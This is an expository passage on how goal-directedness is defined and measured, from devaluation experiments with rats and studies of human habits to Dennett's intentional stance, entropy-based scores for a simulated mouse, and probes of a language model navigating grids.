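Adams and Dickinson then took the lever away and injected the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they had eaten one of the two foods. They repeated this until the rats avoided that food. For some rats it was the food they had earned, and for others it was the food that had come free. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced pellets.

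Rats that had come to dislike the food they earned by pressing the lever pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill and disliked one kind of pellet, so neither illness nor a general distrust of food explains the difference.

Withholding the pellets during the test was important because a rat that still received them could have learned to stop pressing after getting a pellet it disliked, even if it had not connected the lever with that food beforehand. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was now bad. Thorndike's explanation predicts that both groups would press equally often, because earlier pellets had strengthened the habit in both and nothing had since weakened it in only one.

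The rats might still have slowed down for a simpler reason. They may have come to associate the lever with the food, and so disliked being near it after the illness. Dickinson and other colleagues addressed this possibility in *Bidirectional Instrumental Conditioning* (1996). Their rats could push a single pole left or right, and each direction earned a different food. After one food had lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Dislike of the pole could not explain this, because both directions used the same pole. The rats must have learned which movement went with which food.

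A rat that keeps pressing is harder to interpret. In 1991 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson reported an experiment in which rats fell ill once, after a single session of pressing for a new food. They kept pressing in a later test unless they had tasted the food again in between. Apparently the illness could make the food taste bad, but the rats didn't find this out until they tasted it again. An experimenter who left out this tasting might wrongly conclude that the rats were not pressing for the food.

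### Long training

Adams had found no effect of spoiling the food in an earlier study, published in 1980, possibly because the rats had had too much practice. He tested this in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982). Some rats earned 100 pellets before he made them ill, and others earned 500. After going off the food, the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less, but those with 500 pressed about as much as rats that had never gone off it. Psychologists call the behaviour of the 500-pellet group a habit, meaning a response that a familiar situation sets off whether or not the animal now wants the result.

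The rats with long training kept pressing when the food no longer came, but their pressing depended least on whether they wanted it. An observer looking only for persistence could easily mistake them for the rats most determined to get the food.

Long training does not always have this effect. Rats that learn two acts for two different foods often remain sensitive to a loss in the food's value. Michael Steinfeld and Mark Bouton (2021) found that when rats had formed a habit in one box, moving them to a different box could make their pressing depend on the food's value again. Those rats had evidently not forgotten what pressing produced. A rat that fails the test in one place may therefore still have learned the connection, so the observer should not treat "habitual" as a permanent description of the animal.

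### Breaking the link between act and food

An experimenter can also make the act useless for getting the reward while leaving the reward as attractive as ever. Lynn Hammond published an experiment like this in 1980, with thirsty rats that pressed a lever for water. Suppose a rat has a one-in-twenty chance of getting water in each second when it presses, and no chance in any other second, so it has to press to drink. Now suppose that water also comes with a one-in-twenty chance in each second when the rat does not press. Presses lead to water just as often as before, but the rat would get as much by doing nothing.

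Hammond's rats pressed the lever much less when free water made pressing pointless. Presses still produced drinks at the same rate, so if each drink after a press had merely strengthened the habit, it is not obvious why the rats would have slowed down. But the free water might have distracted them or given them something else to do, so this result is more convincing alongside the experiments with spoiled food.

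Wayne Hershberger reversed the link altogether in *An Approach Through the Looking-Glass* (1986). A bowl of food moved in the same direction as a chick at twice its speed, retreating when the chick approached and following when it walked away. If the chick walks towards the bowl at 10 centimetres per second, the bowl retreats at 20 and the gap grows by 10 centimetres every second. If the chick walks away at the same speed, the gap shrinks by 10 centimetres every second, so it has to walk away from the food to get it. The chicks did not learn to do this and kept running after the bowl.

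In an ordinary yard, a chick that runs to food from any direction, and follows it when it moves, clearly seems to be pursuing a goal. Hershberger's experiment suggests that the chick runs towards food whether or not this brings it closer. But the setting was very strange, and the chick might have a flexible goal of eating that it can pursue only by approaching what it sees. Similarly, someone steering a boat by looking in a mirror may turn the wrong way for a long time and still want to reach the shore.

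A process that fails these tests may still have a goal in some sense. The bacteria that could not digest galactose still swam towards it, and a moth flies towards scent on a poisoned surface, so both would fail. The tests require an act to change with the value of its result, which is a stricter idea of goal-directedness than one that includes the moth's flight.

### Habits in people

A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty seemed to show that practice turns people's actions into habits too. People pressed buttons to earn snacks, some on a single day and others over three days. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it appealing. Those with one day of practice pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days pressed about as much as before.

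*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (Sanne de Wit and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to create habits by giving people more practice. Two were independent repetitions of the 2009 experiment. Two more used a task in which people acted to avoid something unpleasant, and the fifth used a task in which they had to withhold responses that no longer earned anything valuable. Long training did not make people less sensitive to the results of their actions in any of the five.

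Eva Pool and colleagues (2022) then ran a larger study in four laboratories, with the method registered in advance, and again found no overall effect of training. When they looked at individual differences, less stressed people did seem to become more habitual with practice, while more stressed people already acted habitually after moderate training. They had not planned this analysis, so the result needs an independent test.

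People do have habits, and Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) exposed them by giving participants too little time to think. The participants practised pressing particular keys in response to particular symbols, and then had to learn that some of the keys had changed places. With enough time, they pressed the correct keys. When they had to respond very quickly, those with long practice often pressed the old ones. A habit can therefore be present without showing in what someone eventually does, because slower, more deliberate control overrides it. The experiment changed the correct response rather than the value of a reward, so it does not directly settle the dispute about snacks. It does show that the time an observer allows for a response can determine which kind of control she sees.

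### What the rat must have learned

An experimenter can run the test without assuming that rats have representations. She spoils the food, counts the presses and compares the groups. She can even define "goal-directed" as sensitivity to changes in the value of the result and in the link between act and result, as Russell defined hunger by a pattern of behaviour.

The usual explanation of the result does involve representations. During the test there is no food in the box and the lever is the same for both groups, so the difference between them must come from something the rats have retained. In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed treating an action as intentional if it depends on a belief that the act causes the result and a desire for that result. An experimenter tests for the belief by breaking the link between act and food, and for the desire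 by changing the food's value. They thought an action has to pass both tests to count as intentional.

This is close to what Tolman meant by a thought in 1920. He imagined a man in a burning hotel who stops to think instead of rushing at every door. The sight of a door brings to mind the corridor behind it, then the stairs and then the street, and he acts once he has thought of a way out. Tolman defined such thoughts as internal presentations of what the man would perceive if he carried out some act, without mentioning how they feel. A rat that slows down after its food has become bad may be doing something similar, but thinking only one step ahead.

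On a weaker interpretation, the rat may have kept only a link between pressing and a particular taste. When it is about to press, the link revives the taste, and the acquired disgust stops it. The rat would not need to picture itself eating later. The link would still count as a simple representation of an end, because it represents what a press leads to and helps determine whether the rat presses. The bacterium's record of past sugar concentrations is much more limited, because it does not connect different acts with different results.

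We infer representations from the rat's behaviour. The inference is a good one, because the experiments with spoiled food are hard to explain unless the rat retains some information about which act leads to which food. It goes beyond the observations, just as a doctor's inference from a rash to a virus does.

Passing the test may not be enough for a system to have a goal of its own. Suppose a heating controller records which of two switches warms the room, and stops using a switch when it no longer helps reach the temperature its owner has set. It would respond both to a broken link between switch and heat and to a changed target. Someone who thought that an ordinary thermostat only serves its owner's purpose could say the same of this controller. The test separates acts that depend on their results from acts that don't, but it doesn't determine whose purpose the results serve.

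### Failure and what follows it

Xabier Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), also look at what a system does when things go wrong, but they start from a problem with defining goals as end states rather than from beliefs and desires. If a goal is the state towards which a system tends, then every animal's goal would be to die, and no system could ever fail, because whatever state it reached would have been its goal.

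They propose instead that goal-directed behaviour has a characteristic course from beginning to end. The goal has to shape the behaviour from the start. Someone who finds a fifty-euro note in the street was not walking there to find it, although bending down to pick it up is directed at the note. During the act, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances and switch to another method if something blocks the first.

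The agent must also respond appropriately to the outcome of the act. After a success, it goes on to something else. After a failure, it may adjust its method, try a different one or give up and turn to another goal that makes sense given the failure. Repeating the act may or may not indicate a goal. It is reasonable to knock on a door several times, but a faulty washing machine that runs the same programme repeatedly is not trying to get the clothes clean.

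These criteria help describe a rat that has had long training. No food comes during the test, so its first few unrewarded presses are like knocking again. Its behaviour when pellets return is more revealing. If the rat presses, leaves the pellet uneaten and presses again, getting the food no longer brings the act to a sensible end. If it soon stops, it is still sensitive to what its presses produce, although it had to experience the bad result first. An observer who records only the number of presses before the pellets return cannot distinguish these two cases.

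Barandiaran and Rama require all these possible outcomes to be implicit in the behaviour while it happens, even though only one will occur. They note that behaviourists might call this a set of dispositions and cognitive scientists might call it representations of possible futures. Enactivists, who explain the mind through an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, have their own terms for it. Barandiaran and Rama therefore treat representation as one interpretation of the required flexibility, not as part of its definition. But calling this flexibility a disposition does not by itself explain how a rat can respond to a change in food that is not in front of it.

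They also have to explain what makes one outcome a success and another an error. They argue that habits support one another and together form an organisation that tends to maintain itself. A single habit reinforces itself, since each repetition makes the next more likely. But they think that one habit alone is more like a parasite than an agent, and that norms for the agent arise only from a whole web of habits. A movement is an error if it does not fit with the other movements and goals that depend on it.

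This locates the norm in the individual's present organisation, without appeal to natural selection or a designer. But a web of habits can be coherent and still be bad for the person who has it. A heavy drinker's friendships, evenings and daily routine may all support his drinking, so that giving it up would disrupt nearly everything. If the only standard is whether the web maintains itself, stopping looks like a mistake. Barandiaran and Rama could appeal to the needs of his body, but they leave the question of how bodily norms carry over to behaviour for other work.

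Their main example is an error that infants of about eight to twelve months make. An adult hides a toy in place A, and the infant finds it there at least three times. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant reaches for A again. More trials at A make the mistake more likely, and infants who stand up for the B trials do better than those who stay seated. When infants only have to look for the toy, not reach for it, they do not reliably make the mistake.

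Barandiaran and Rama conclude that a habit of reaching to A conflicts with a search guided by the recent sight of the toy at B. The infant is trying to get the toy, but its looking and reaching do not match. This is a persuasive reason to count the behaviour as goal-directed even though the infant reaches to the wrong place. In one experiment they cite, infants looked at the people around them more often just after searching in the wrong place, as one would expect if they were surprised.

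An overtrained rat goes to the right lever for a food it no longer wants, whereas the infant still wants the toy but looks in the wrong place. One way to check that the infant still wants the toy is to see whether it tries B as soon as it finds A empty. Experimenters usually start a new trial at that point, so there is little published evidence about this, which surprised Barandiaran and Rama. Psychologists who run such experiments told them that some infants do go straight from A to B.

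## Measuring goal-directedness in a simulated mouse

Spoiling a rat's food can show whether the rat presses a lever to get that food, but it doesn't measure how goal-directed the rat is compared with a thermostat or a falling stone. Computer scientists have tried to calculate how strongly a system's behaviour supports the claim that it has a goal. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should credit a thing with goals when doing so helps us predict what it will do. One example is a simulated mouse on a grid of squares, with a piece of cheese to its left or right. The observer can run the simulation as often as she likes, and she knows every move the mouse could have made.

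### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of making such predictions. From the physical stance, we start from "the actual state of the particular system" (quoted in Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*) and apply the laws of nature. From the design stance, we rely on what we know or assume about the thing's design, often without looking inside. This is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring at the time they set. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. Someone playing chess against a computer can expect it to protect its queen without knowing anything about its program.

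Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), contrasted two views of belief. Realists think having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an observer can often guess reliably. Interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett wanted to keep something of both. He imagined Martians who could predict human behaviour from physics alone, and argued that they would miss real patterns. He described these patterns as "absorbing physical perturbations", in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. For example, if a road is closed, a woman who has promised to be home for dinner will take another route and probably still arrive. Nagel's plasticity and persistence describe much the same thing.

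According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), an object is an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally, whether or not it really has beliefs. This definition is broad enough that Dennett included thermostats. We can say that a thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, wanted the room to be at 65 and thought that closing the switch would warm it.

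In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett looked for a condition that would make talk of goals worthwhile. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. A physiologist who described each of these mechanisms would probably find no physiological feature that they all shared and the rest of the animal's behaviour lacked. They are united by leading to food, so mentioning the goal tells us something that the physiology leaves out. A simple thermostat does one thing in one way, so a description of its switch leaves out very little.

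### Agent or device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) showed how to calculate which stance to take towards a system. They describe a device by a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. AlphaGo's neural network, which plays the board game go, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. For a thermostat, the device description ("start heating if the room is too cold") and the agent description ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally simple.

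Let *A* be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and *D* its probability if the system is a device. If the observer begins by thinking both equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

For example, if *A* is 9 in 1,000 and *D* is 1 in 1,000, the probability that the system is an agent is 90 per cent. *A* is an average over agents with different goals, and *D* is an average over devices with different rules. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a description *n* bits long a weight of 2^(−*n*), so each extra bit halves the weight.

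They tried a simpler version on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move based only on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons by the quickest route, with some mistakes. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
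|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The roundabout trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was much harder to reach. The result for random movement is misleading because the calculation assumes that one of the two descriptions must be right, and neither fits random movement well.

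The classification can also change when the observer considers another description. On one run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then went to the green one. The device description was better when agents could have only one goal throughout, but the agent description was far better once Orseau and colleagues allowed an agent to change its goal. They also classed a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals they had allowed. They accept that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge, and call their definition of agency "relative" for this reason.

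### The mouse and the cheese

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare the hypothesis that a system has a goal with chance, rather than with a rival mechanism. Their mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse observes where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not.

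To test whether the mouse is after the cheese, the observer writes down a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a value. Here getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The mouse's policy, *π*, is the probability of each move in each situation. The hypothesis that the mouse is optimising *U* should also cover a mouse that sometimes fails. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that the mouse could achieve and, for each one, find the most random policy that achieves it. In technical terms, this is the policy with the highest entropy. It assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. These policies make up the maximum entropy policy set, and the maximum entropy goal-directedness of *π* with respect to *U* is

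MEG(*π*, *U*) = max E[ Σ ( log *π*′(*d* | *s*) − log (1/*n*) ) ].

The sum covers all the mouse's decisions. For each decision, *d* is the move it makes, *s* is what it observes beforehand and *n* is the number of moves available. E is the average over what the mouse does when it follows *π*. The maximum is over every policy *π*′ in the set, so the observer uses the policy that best predicts the mouse's moves. Subtracting log (1/*n*) removes the accuracy the observer would get by treating every move as equally likely.

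This mouse makes one decision between two moves. If it goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, the best prediction is a policy that does so with the same probability. With logarithms to base 2, which give a result in bits, the score is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit. For one that goes there 80 per cent of the time, the second term is about −0.26 and the third about −0.46, so the score is about 0.28 bits. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for the first two mice are 0.69 and 0.19.)

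A mouse that always turns left also scores 0, although its behaviour is perfectly predictable. It gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would, and the hypothesis that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict its turns. But if the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score 1 bit. The observer has to move the cheese to distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that can only turn left.

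MacDermott and colleagues recognise that a system's score can change when its surroundings change. They contrast their measure with an earlier proposal by Kenton and colleagues (2023), under which a system is an agent only if it would adapt when its actions had different consequences. That test would exclude the toy, but its result is either yes or no, and it depends on which parts of the model the observer labels as mechanisms.

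A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because it misses the cheese more reliably than chance would explain and the measure does not distinguish seeking from avoiding. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to separate the two could make the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance.

The highest possible score depends on the size of the task. Ten choices between two moves allow up to 10 bits, because each choice can add up to one bit of evidence of a goal. A high total may therefore come from a long task rather than from more strongly goal-directed behaviour.

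### A marble that scores full marks

A marble in a bowl can score as highly as the mouse. Suppose an observer releases the marble on the left or right at random and treats the direction it rolls as its decision. The marble always rolls away from the side where it started, so it reaches the bottom. If she gives reaching the bottom a value of +1, the calculation is the same as for the perfect mouse, and the marble scores 1 bit.

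She could reply that a marble on the left side can only roll right. If she allows it one possible move in each position, then *n* is 1 and the score is 0. But the formula doesn't specify how many moves to allow, and the mouse's program may also fix every move it makes. The mouse differs from the marble because a different program could send the same body the other way, while no small change inside the marble would make it roll uphill. She has to know this before she can calculate the score.

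Comparing the marble with a device avoids some of this difficulty. "Roll downhill" is a short rule that predicts the marble's every move, so assuming a goal doesn't improve the prediction. Beating chance is much easier than beating the best mechanical description, and a thermostat also beats chance. If the room is too cold half the time and the thermostat always switches the heater correctly, each on-or-off decision scores 1 bit.

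### No cheese and no choice

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) tested the mouse example against difficult cases, first by removing the cheese. The mouse then can't get any cheese whatever it does, so every way of moving is equally good. They concluded that random wandering becomes indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that the definition counts every agent as directed towards anything outside its influence.

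A proposition in the 2024 paper implies the opposite, because it states that a system scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. In the proof, every policy achieves the same average utility, so the maximum entropy policy set contains only the uniformly random policy, which predicts no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proposition in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the *highest* score any behaviour could get here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They are equal only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed towards the cheese by this measure.

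The definition is too strict in this case. A mouse in a grid with no cheese scores 0, even though it may well be looking for some, as a cat may wait at an empty mousehole. The observer can avoid this problem by putting cheese in the grid on some runs and seeing whether the same policy finds it.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replaced the mouse with a stone, which cannot move and so has only one option at each decision. According to another of the 2024 propositions, the score can never exceed the sum of log *n* over all the decisions, where *n* is the number of options. For the stone, log *n* is always zero, so its score cannot exceed zero.

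Rajcic and Søgaard also consider replacing the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse ends up in whichever way it goes. They doubt that the proposition about influence applies, because one can model the mouse as choosing between two routes. As stated, the proposition requires that there be no causal path from the decision to the utility, and an observer might reasonably draw such a path here. But the proof requires only that all policies do equally well, which is still true. The mouse therefore scores 0 for the goal of ending up in the black hole, however the observer draws the diagram. This seems right, since its movements provide no evidence that it wanted to be there. It could score more if one route was shorter and the observer also recorded how quickly it fell in, but she would then be testing a different goal.

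### How finely to describe the goal

A mouse that runs to cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or relief from hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could distinguish two goals that differ only in that one has an extra condition.

Runs on which the two goals require different moves help to distinguish them. Suppose each run has cheese on one side only, with cheddar on half the runs and brie on the other half. A mouse that always goes to the cheddar but turns at random when there is brie gets cheese on three quarters of the runs. "It wants cheese" then scores 0.19 bits and "it wants cheddar" scores 0.5 bits. For a mouse that always takes whichever cheese is there, "it wants cheese" scores 1 bit and "it wants cheddar" still scores 0.5 bits.

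MacDermott and colleagues let an observer who does not know the goal search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. They did this in a simulated world of 40 squares, where an agent had to cross from one corner to another without being blown over a cliff. With respect to the reward they had set, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 18.9 when they extended the goal to four squares, because an easier task gives less evidence of a goal. The best-fitting utility function still scored about 35 with four squares, because the agent always went to the nearest one, so a narrower goal than the one they had set predicted its behaviour better.

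This supports part of the objection, because a search for the best-fitting goal can return one that nobody intended. The agent had no reason to visit the farther squares, so its behaviour gave no evidence about whether it would have accepted them. The observer would have to block the nearest square to find out.

One of their theorems implies that if the mouse's moves affect its fullness only through whether it gets the cheese, the best score for cheese cannot be lower than the best score for fullness. The measure therefore can't show that the mouse wants the cheese *only* in order to be full. The experimenter can separate the two goals by feeding the mouse before half of the runs. If the mouse turns at random on those runs, fullness scores 0.5 bits and cheese 0.19, as with the cheddar and the brie.

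Some goals, such as "get cheese" and "get cheese until next March", will predict the same behaviour in every run, however many the experimenter arranges. People usually prefer the simpler description, and Orseau and colleagues likewise give simpler descriptions more weight. This is a sensible way to choose between descriptions that fit equally well, but the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence for the choice.

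### Two mice

In Rajcic and Søgaard's last example, two mice look for the same cheese. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other does, and they move at the same time. Each mouse's decision affects the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the method does not allow.

An observer can remove this loop by dividing the run into steps. If the mice move at the same moment, neither can react to the other's move until the next step. The observer can then treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings, provided that it reacts in a fixed way to what it sees. The calculation also counts a bluff as evidence that the first mouse wants cheese, if moving away from the cheese draws the rival off and so gets the first mouse more cheese in the end.

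The difficulty returns if each mouse works out what the other is *planning*. Changing the first mouse's policy would then change the second's too, so without a theory of how both reason, the observer couldn't calculate how well the first would have done under a different policy. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the available methods for such cases become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. None of the 2024 propositions helps, since they all assume a single utility function. The measure is therefore limited to settings where the observer can model how everything else behaves.

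Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because each score describes how well a formal model fits a system. They are right that the observer chooses the variables, but once she has specified what the mouse can do, what it can observe and which outcomes count, those choices determine its score. The measured length of a coastline similarly depends on the length of the ruler, yet two surveyors with the same ruler should get the same answer.

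### Where the system ends

The observer also decides what belongs to the system, and *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) argues that this decision determines whether there is a goal at all. Samengo describes goal-directed behavior as many different starting states leading to a few final ones, as when a football from anywhere in the stadium ends up in the net. The entropy of the system falls because an observer can no longer tell from the final state where it began. An observer therefore needs to see more than one successful trip to conclude that a car is driving itself.

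Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being who guards a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so they all end up on the left. With ten molecules, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to distribute them between the chambers at the start and only one at the end, so the entropy falls by 10 bits. An observer who looks only at the gas could say that it "wants" to shrink. But the demon has to record where each molecule came from. If the observer also includes the demon and its memory in the system, no information has disappeared, the entropy has not fallen, and there is no goal.

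Samengo thinks the same is true of living things. A plant grows because we count the material that grows each spring as the plant and leave out what falls to the ground each autumn. She concludes that observers create purposeful agents by drawing boundaries, and that these agents do not exist in themselves.

Any local fall in entropy meets her criterion, so a freezing pond would have a goal, as would nearly everything that fits Flint's definition of an optimising system. She adds that in practice observers credit a system with purpose only when they can't easily see where its order comes from. That may explain how people talk about purpose, but it makes whether a system has a goal depend on what the observer doesn't know.

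Drawing a boundary also seems less creative than she suggests. Suppose an experimenter watches which way the mouse turns and slides the cheese in front of it, so that the mouse gets the cheese from any starting point. If the observer treats the mouse's turn as the decision, every policy gets the cheese and the mouse scores 0. If the observer treats the placing of the cheese as the decision, the experimenter scores 1 bit. The boundary determines which of the two the observer is measuring, but the experimenter brings the mouse and cheese together wherever the observer draws it.

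### Looking inside

A mouse that misses the cheese may not want it, or may not be able to find it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe an approach by Everitt and colleagues (2025) for distinguishing these explanations. It involves measuring what a system can do in controlled conditions, then comparing its performance with the best those abilities allow. Other researchers have looked at what happens inside the system.

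Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, reasoned that a system must look further ahead if only a few situations bring a reward. They therefore counted a policy as more goal-directed the more likely it was to come from pursuing such sparse rewards rather than ordinary ones. As a rough equivalent, they trained copies of a language model on mathematics problems, with feedback either on every token (a word or piece of a word) or on a single token chosen at random. They then trained a second program to tell these copies apart by their activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. This still worked when the copies had trained on a different set of problems. The result shows that training leaves recognisable traces, but it is unclear why feedback on one token should make a model more goal-directed.

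Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and another program could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. However, a network's activations on a particular input may be much easier to interpret than its weights, which are its fixed settings. These networks also only sorted points into groups, so they had no obvious goals to find.

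In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of evidence. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid one step at a time, and gave it a complete text map. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes. For each size and density of walls, they made ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

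When the researchers evaluated the model's moves against decoded maps, 97 per cent of those on the smallest grids followed a shortest route, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key on 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

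Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before the model began to reason. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the real goal, even on the largest grids. The researchers treated these reconstructions as the model's beliefs about the grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. They infer that many of the errors came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from the lack of a goal.

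This explanation is reasonable, but the figure needs a comparison. In an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so even an unrelated map would make some mistakes look correct. The real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did, with averages of about 87 and 82.5 per cent across the grid sizes. Arghal and colleagues think choosing a single square for the goal discarded some of the model's uncertainty.

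A second probe tested for plans in the model's activations. It predicted the model's next move 66 per cent of the time from activations after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly on 7 per cent of runs from activations before reasoning, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. So the activations carried some information about later moves, though not much.

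Finding information inside a system does not show that the system uses it. To test whether the model used the information it contained, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had read the map had no effect. They describe the causal link between these representations and behaviour as an open question.

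Even a clear causal link would leave some of the earlier questions unanswered. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but registers only that it is looking for something yellow. An observer who found "yellow thing" in the mouse's brain would still need to know what yellow things had been in its surroundings, and what the mouse did when it found one that wasn't cheese. They also cite El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found that brain cells in real mice tracked progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal by following its progress, without representing the goal itself. An observer who looked only for a representation of the cheese might then miss how the mouse finds it.

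Looking inside an animal can therefore explain a failure whose cause is unclear from behaviour alone, such as a wrong turn made because the animal's map is wrong. It doesn't by itself show how broadly to describe the goal, or whether having a goal requires an inner state that represents an outcome.

Some later work has returned to behaviour. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), who drew on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. The test grades an artificial system's purpose partly by whether the system keeps to its goal when someone tries to redirect it. This criterion is close to persistence, but it can mislead, because a system can be as easy to redirect as a thermostat and still pursue each target effectively.

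### The marks behind the numbers

Of the marks of goal-directedness, the mouse's score best captures adaptation. To score well, the mouse has to go left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right, a kind of match that Sommerhoff called directive correlation. The 2024 measure adds a scale, on which a mouse that turns towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time falls between a perfect mouse and a random one.

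The score reflects selective use less directly. It depends on the mouse responding to something that correlates with the position of the cheese, but not on what that something is. If a lamp always stands beside the cheese, a mouse that follows the light scores as well as one that smells its food. The observer can find out which cue the mouse is using by moving the lamp. She must also keep the mouse's own moves out of her description of the outcome, to avoid the problem raised by the magnet. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any completely predictable policy gets the highest score with respect to its own actions, so the mouse that always turns left scores 1 bit for the goal of turning left.

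The formula does not measure co-adaptation. It includes the mouse's moves, its observations and the results, but not how its legs, nose and brain work together, and a simulated mouse needs none of these parts. A program with a two-line table, "cheese left, go left; cheese right, go right", gets the same score as an animal whose parts feed, repair and depend on one another. Orseau and colleagues also judge a system only by its inputs and outputs, so its body affects their result only through its behaviour.

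The measures also require a list of decisions, which is hard to supply for an oak. One could count each new root as a choice of direction, but choices of direction don't describe how the tree's leaves, wood and roots make one another. The formulas also don't require the outcome to be good for the system, so a mouse that always ran to poisoned cheese would still score 1 bit.
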